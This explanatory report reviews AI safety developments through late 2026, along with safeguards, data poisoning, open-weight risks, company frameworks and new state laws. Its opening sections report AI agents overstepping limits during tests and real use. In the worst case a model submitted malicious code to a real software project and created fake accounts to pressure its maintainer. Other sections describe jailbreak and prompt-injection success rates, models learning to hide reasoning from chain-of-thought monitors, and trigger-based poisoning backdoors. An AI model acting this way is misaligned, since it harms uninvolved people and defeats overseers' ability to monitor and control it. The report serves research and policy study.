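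On 28 July, UK AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had given the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet.

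Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that this caused no real-world harm.

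*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four more incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. In each, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to real systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

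All these incidents began in tests with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Some evidence comes from outside tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers actions that Claude took on real websites, where it usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. The Center for AI Safety also mentions a personal AI agent that hacked into a gym's administrative system after its user asked it to book a class.

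### Whether the laboratory caveat still holds

The studies described in the First Key Update found models that recognised when they were being tested. The UK incident was different because Mythos 5 mistakenly treated a real person as part of a test.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack offline. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

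Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor arguments. For instance, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they knew too little about the training to confirm it.

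The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
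| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but their outputs also raised far more often the possibility that the run was a test of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5's outputs raised it in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not be confident that better alignment caused the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because its outputs described its tools' responses as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it might have acted differently with real ones.

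The October 2025 caveat no longer holds for harmful behaviour, which has now affected real systems and people. It still partly holds for test awareness, because none of these incidents shows a model behaving well for evaluators and then badly for users. But test awareness now limits what evaluators can conclude about the newest models, including whether they are safer than the models they replaced.

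### Jobs and AI companions

The January report predicted that general-purpose AI would automate a wide range of tasks, with uncertain effects on employment. By October 2025 many workers had adopted it, but several studies found no discernible effect on total employment or wages. One study did find that employment might be declining among young workers in AI-intensive roles, and others found declines in translation and in occupations where AI can do novices' tasks.

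Goldman Sachs has since counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, which is small for the US economy. Companies may attribute layoffs to AI too readily, but the count also leaves out young people they never hired.

AI companions are systems designed for ongoing personal relationships with their users. The January report had no separate section on them, but by October some services reported tens of millions of active users. Some studies suggested that companions might reduce loneliness and depression, while others pointed to emotional dependence and the reinforcement of harmful beliefs. There were also reported cases of self-harm. In a Gallup survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (404 Media, *Massive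 New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show whether companions made them lonelier or lonely people were more likely to use them.

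## What the Second Key Update found about safeguards and risk management

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". Developers trained models to refuse dangerous requests, but people could get around the refusals with low to moderate effort. Users found ways past the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release, and researchers undid GPT-3.5's safeguards by training it on ten examples of harmful text.

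The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that attacks on new models were succeeding somewhat less often and that developers were combining several safeguards instead of relying on one. More companies had also published plans for handling dangerous abilities. No one knew how much harm these measures prevented, partly because new models came out too quickly for researchers to test their safeguards under realistic conditions.

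### Safeguards during training

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. This seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But the datasets used to train leading models are too large to check completely. Some dangerous knowledge is also useful, and removing everything relevant to hacking would probably leave a model bad at programming.

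Reinforcement learning from human feedback is limited by the judgement of the people rating the answers. A study in the January report found that, on especially hard questions, training for human approval made a model's mistakes harder to spot without making its answers more accurate. In 2025 researchers looked for ways to correct misleading patterns in the ratings and gave raters AI tools that point out errors. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still considered the reliability of such tools limited, and companies had not disclosed how much they used them to train their most advanced models.

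In adversarial training, developers create attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them. The method relies on specific examples, so attackers look for attacks that the examples didn't cover. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Safety training also carries over poorly to languages that are rare in the training data. Later training can also damage a model's behavior in unexpected ways. Models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about unrelated topics.

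### Safeguards while a model is in use

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add checks that are separate from the model. Filters examine users' requests and the model's answers, while other monitors examine its internal computations or its chain of thought. If a monitor flags something, the company can log it, block the answer or shut the system down. Bengio and colleagues rated content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

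Chain-of-thought monitoring can fail if developers penalise a model for suspicious reasoning. The model may learn to leave that reasoning out while still producing the harmful result, so the monitor doesn't detect a problem. Training a model on the content of its chain of thought therefore gives developers less reason to trust the chain of thought as evidence.

Some developers require a user to confirm an AI agent's plan before the agent acts. This works for a few important decisions, such as a large purchase, but agents can act much faster than people can review their plans. People also tend to trust automated systems more than they should. Developers can also sandbox an agent by confining it to an isolated environment, but this fails if the isolation is incomplete, as it was in several of the 2026 incidents.

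### Tracing models and their output

Watermarks can help identify AI-generated text, images and audio in circulation. A watermark is a subtle pattern in the choice of words, the pixels or the sound that software can detect. In January 2025, detection was nearly perfect for unaltered content, but simple changes could remove the watermark. Bengio's report compared watermarks to fingerprints, which criminals can easily avoid leaving but which still help investigators.

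The Second Key Update described more robust watermarks, including an image watermark that survives compression and some editing, but reported that attackers could still remove or forge watermarks with relatively simple processing. Watermarks are therefore more useful for studying how AI content spreads than for catching someone determined to hide its origin. File formats that record how content was made have also improved, and cryptographic signatures make these records hard to counterfeit.

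Labels give people only limited help. In one study cited in the January report, warning labels raised the share of deepfakes people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, so people still missed almost four in five.

People investigating an incident may also need to know which model was involved and who authorised its actions. Developers can put a watermark in a model's parameters, and researchers have proposed digital identities for AI agents, with records of what each user has permitted. In November 2025 these identity schemes were too new for anyone to judge whether they would work at scale. Broad tracking could expose legitimate research and private use to surveillance.

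### What layers of safeguards can achieve

Because every safeguard has gaps, developers use several, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. Suppose a system has three safeguards and each stops 90% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, 1 in 1,000 harmful attempts gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Real layers often share weaknesses, so more attempts get through. If 2% of attempts use a disguise that all three layers miss, at least 20 in 1,000 get through, however well the layers block the rest. Shared weaknesses are especially likely when a company builds its filters from models similar to the one they protect.

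Attackers can also work on one layer at a time. Bengio and colleagues cited research showing that attacks designed to break each layer can defeat a system with several layers. In the example above, an attacker who could see which layer had blocked a request, and keep whatever had already worked, would need about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total on average instead of 1,000. Companies can make this harder by not revealing which safeguard caused a refusal.

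### Half of attacks succeed within ten attempts

Prompt injection means giving a model input crafted to make it act against its safeguards or instructions. The Second Key Update reports that sophisticated attackers succeeded at this about half the time when they had ten attempts. The data came from AI developers and covered major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, each tested shortly after release. Success rates fell over that period but were still high.

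If the attempts were independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten would mean a chance of about 6.7% on each, because a 93.3% chance of failing each time gives about a 50% chance of failing all ten. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would then be about 99.9%.

But the attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, so a later attempt may be more likely to work than the first. Some targets are also easier to attack than others. If the first attempt always worked on half of them and no attempt ever worked on the rest, the success rate would be 50% after one attempt or a hundred. The ten-attempt figure therefore cannot be used to work out how often a single attempt works, or how often an attacker would succeed with more attempts.

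The press release from Bengio's office, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), stated that hackers could "break safeguards" in roughly half of cases. This claim is broader than the evidence, which covers one family of attacks on models and not every layer of protection a company might use. A company can also suspend an account after several suspicious requests, or adapt its defences. In one study from the January report, a system blocked more than 95% of attacks of a given kind after a single example.

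The February 2026 edition repeated the ten-attempt finding with slightly newer data. It concluded that safeguards had improved and that harmful outputs were harder to obtain, but that users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. As in January 2025, developers could not fully prevent even well-known harms such as instructions for committing crimes.

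### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere with a model before anyone uses it, by planting documents where developers collect training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The poisoning was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards.

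A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train the 13-billion-parameter models. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smaller ones, but this did not weaken the effect.

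The result also held for a more worrying behaviour at a later stage of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These experiments do not show that 250 documents could make a leading commercial model dangerous. The largest model was small by 2025 standards, and producing gibberish is much simpler than sabotaging a particular company's code. The researchers did not test whether behaviour planted in pre-training survives later safety training. In a separate experiment that taught a model to switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

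The Second Key Update used the study as evidence that getting around safeguards may be becoming cheaper relative to building them. The study counted poisoned documents but did not measure costs for attackers or developers. Souly and colleagues pointed out that defenders also have an advantage, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model.

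### Why open-weight models are harder to protect

Most of the safeguards described above depend on the developer controlling the model. Users can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters and monitors or retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

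Researchers have tried to build protection into a model's parameters. "Unlearning" methods train a model to suppress dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed the effects by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the pre-training data appears more robust, since the model never learns the material. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that even versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability. Bengio and colleagues still described the available techniques as immature.

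In November 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the gap had been shrinking. The February 2026 edition gives the same estimate in its text, but a chart caption puts the gap at "approximately one year". The chart uses an Epoch AI index that combines 39 benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

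If the gap is similar for other dangerous abilities, restrictions on a closed model delay wide access by a year at most. That delay can still be valuable, for example by giving people time to fix software flaws. Open-weight models also have benefits. Researchers can study them independently, hospitals or companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and communities can adapt them to languages that large developers neglect.

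### Company safety frameworks

A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a company's published plan for testing its most capable models and limiting their risks. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The number had more than doubled that year.

The frameworks typically describe how the company will test for dangerous abilities and protect a model's parameters from theft. They also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. For instance, a company might commit to tightening security and adding real-time monitoring before it releases a model that could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Most frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but the companies' plans for the most serious cases vary considerably.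 The table shows four examples from late 2025, as summarised by Bengio and colleagues.

| Company | Main risks covered | Strongest response listed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Halt development until safeguards and security meet a set standard |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Stop development |
| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination | Detailed risk assessment and approval by a committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee |
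| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Heightened safeguards for high-risk scenarios |

Many thresholds are vague. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Nuclear power and aviation use explicit numerical limits on risk, but AI companies generally do not. Many frameworks also fail to connect a model's abilities to the harm they might cause, so outsiders have to infer from a company's actions how much risk it accepts.

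Many of the measures were voluntary, and companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments. One study of earlier commitments to the White House found that companies complied most with those on tracing AI content, through measures such as watermarks, and least with those on securing model parameters. The Australian government's summary of the Second Key Update adds that the companies' commitments are difficult for outsiders to verify.

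The frameworks have had some effect. In 2025 three companies added protections to new models before they had proof that the models were dangerous. But each company ran the tests, interpreted the results and chose the response itself. Bengio and colleagues also thought the variety of frameworks might be useful, because comparing them may show which approaches work best.

### Safety cases and the OECD review

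A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it cannot give a novice substantial help with a cyberattack. The developer would break this into smaller claims and support each with evidence. Two of these might be that the tests cover the relevant skills and that the testers brought out the model's full capabilities.

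Unlike a list of test results, a safety case lets a reviewer see which assumption the conclusion depends on and challenge it. Several leading developers refer to safety cases in their frameworks, but few use them consistently, and experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI. AI developers understand their systems far less well than aircraft engineers understand theirs. Models that recognise tests and behave differently in them also weaken the evidence for any claim based on testing.

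The OECD examined how 20 organisations described their risk management in a voluntary reporting scheme. Most combined numerical measures with expert judgement. Few published their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice. Organisations that volunteer to report are probably more careful than average, so the wider industry may do worse. Other research found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

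### From voluntary schemes to law

The OECD review drew on the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which the G7 countries and the OECD launched in February 2025. The reporting framework was the first international scheme for companies to report publicly on how they manage the risks of advanced AI. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also from 2025, is non-binding guidance that sets out categories of risk and suggested countermeasures for each stage of development and use. The Second Key Update's reference for the Chinese framework mistakenly leads to the text of a Californian law, SB 53.

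The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary too, but it helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. It covers transparency and copyright, and for the most advanced models it adds risk assessment, information security and the reporting of serious incidents. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, including six of the 12 with safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

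Since then, three US states have turned parts of the voluntary approach into law. The details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
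| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. That is little for such a company, so the law may depend more on publicity and the threat of further penalties.

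These laws address companies' ability to abandon their frameworks at will. They do less about vague thresholds, because a company can still publish a framework that commits it to very little. Incident reports may help show where safeguards fail outside the laboratory, which researchers lacked data on throughout 2025. Illinois goes furthest on verification, as the first state to require yearly outside audits of large developers.
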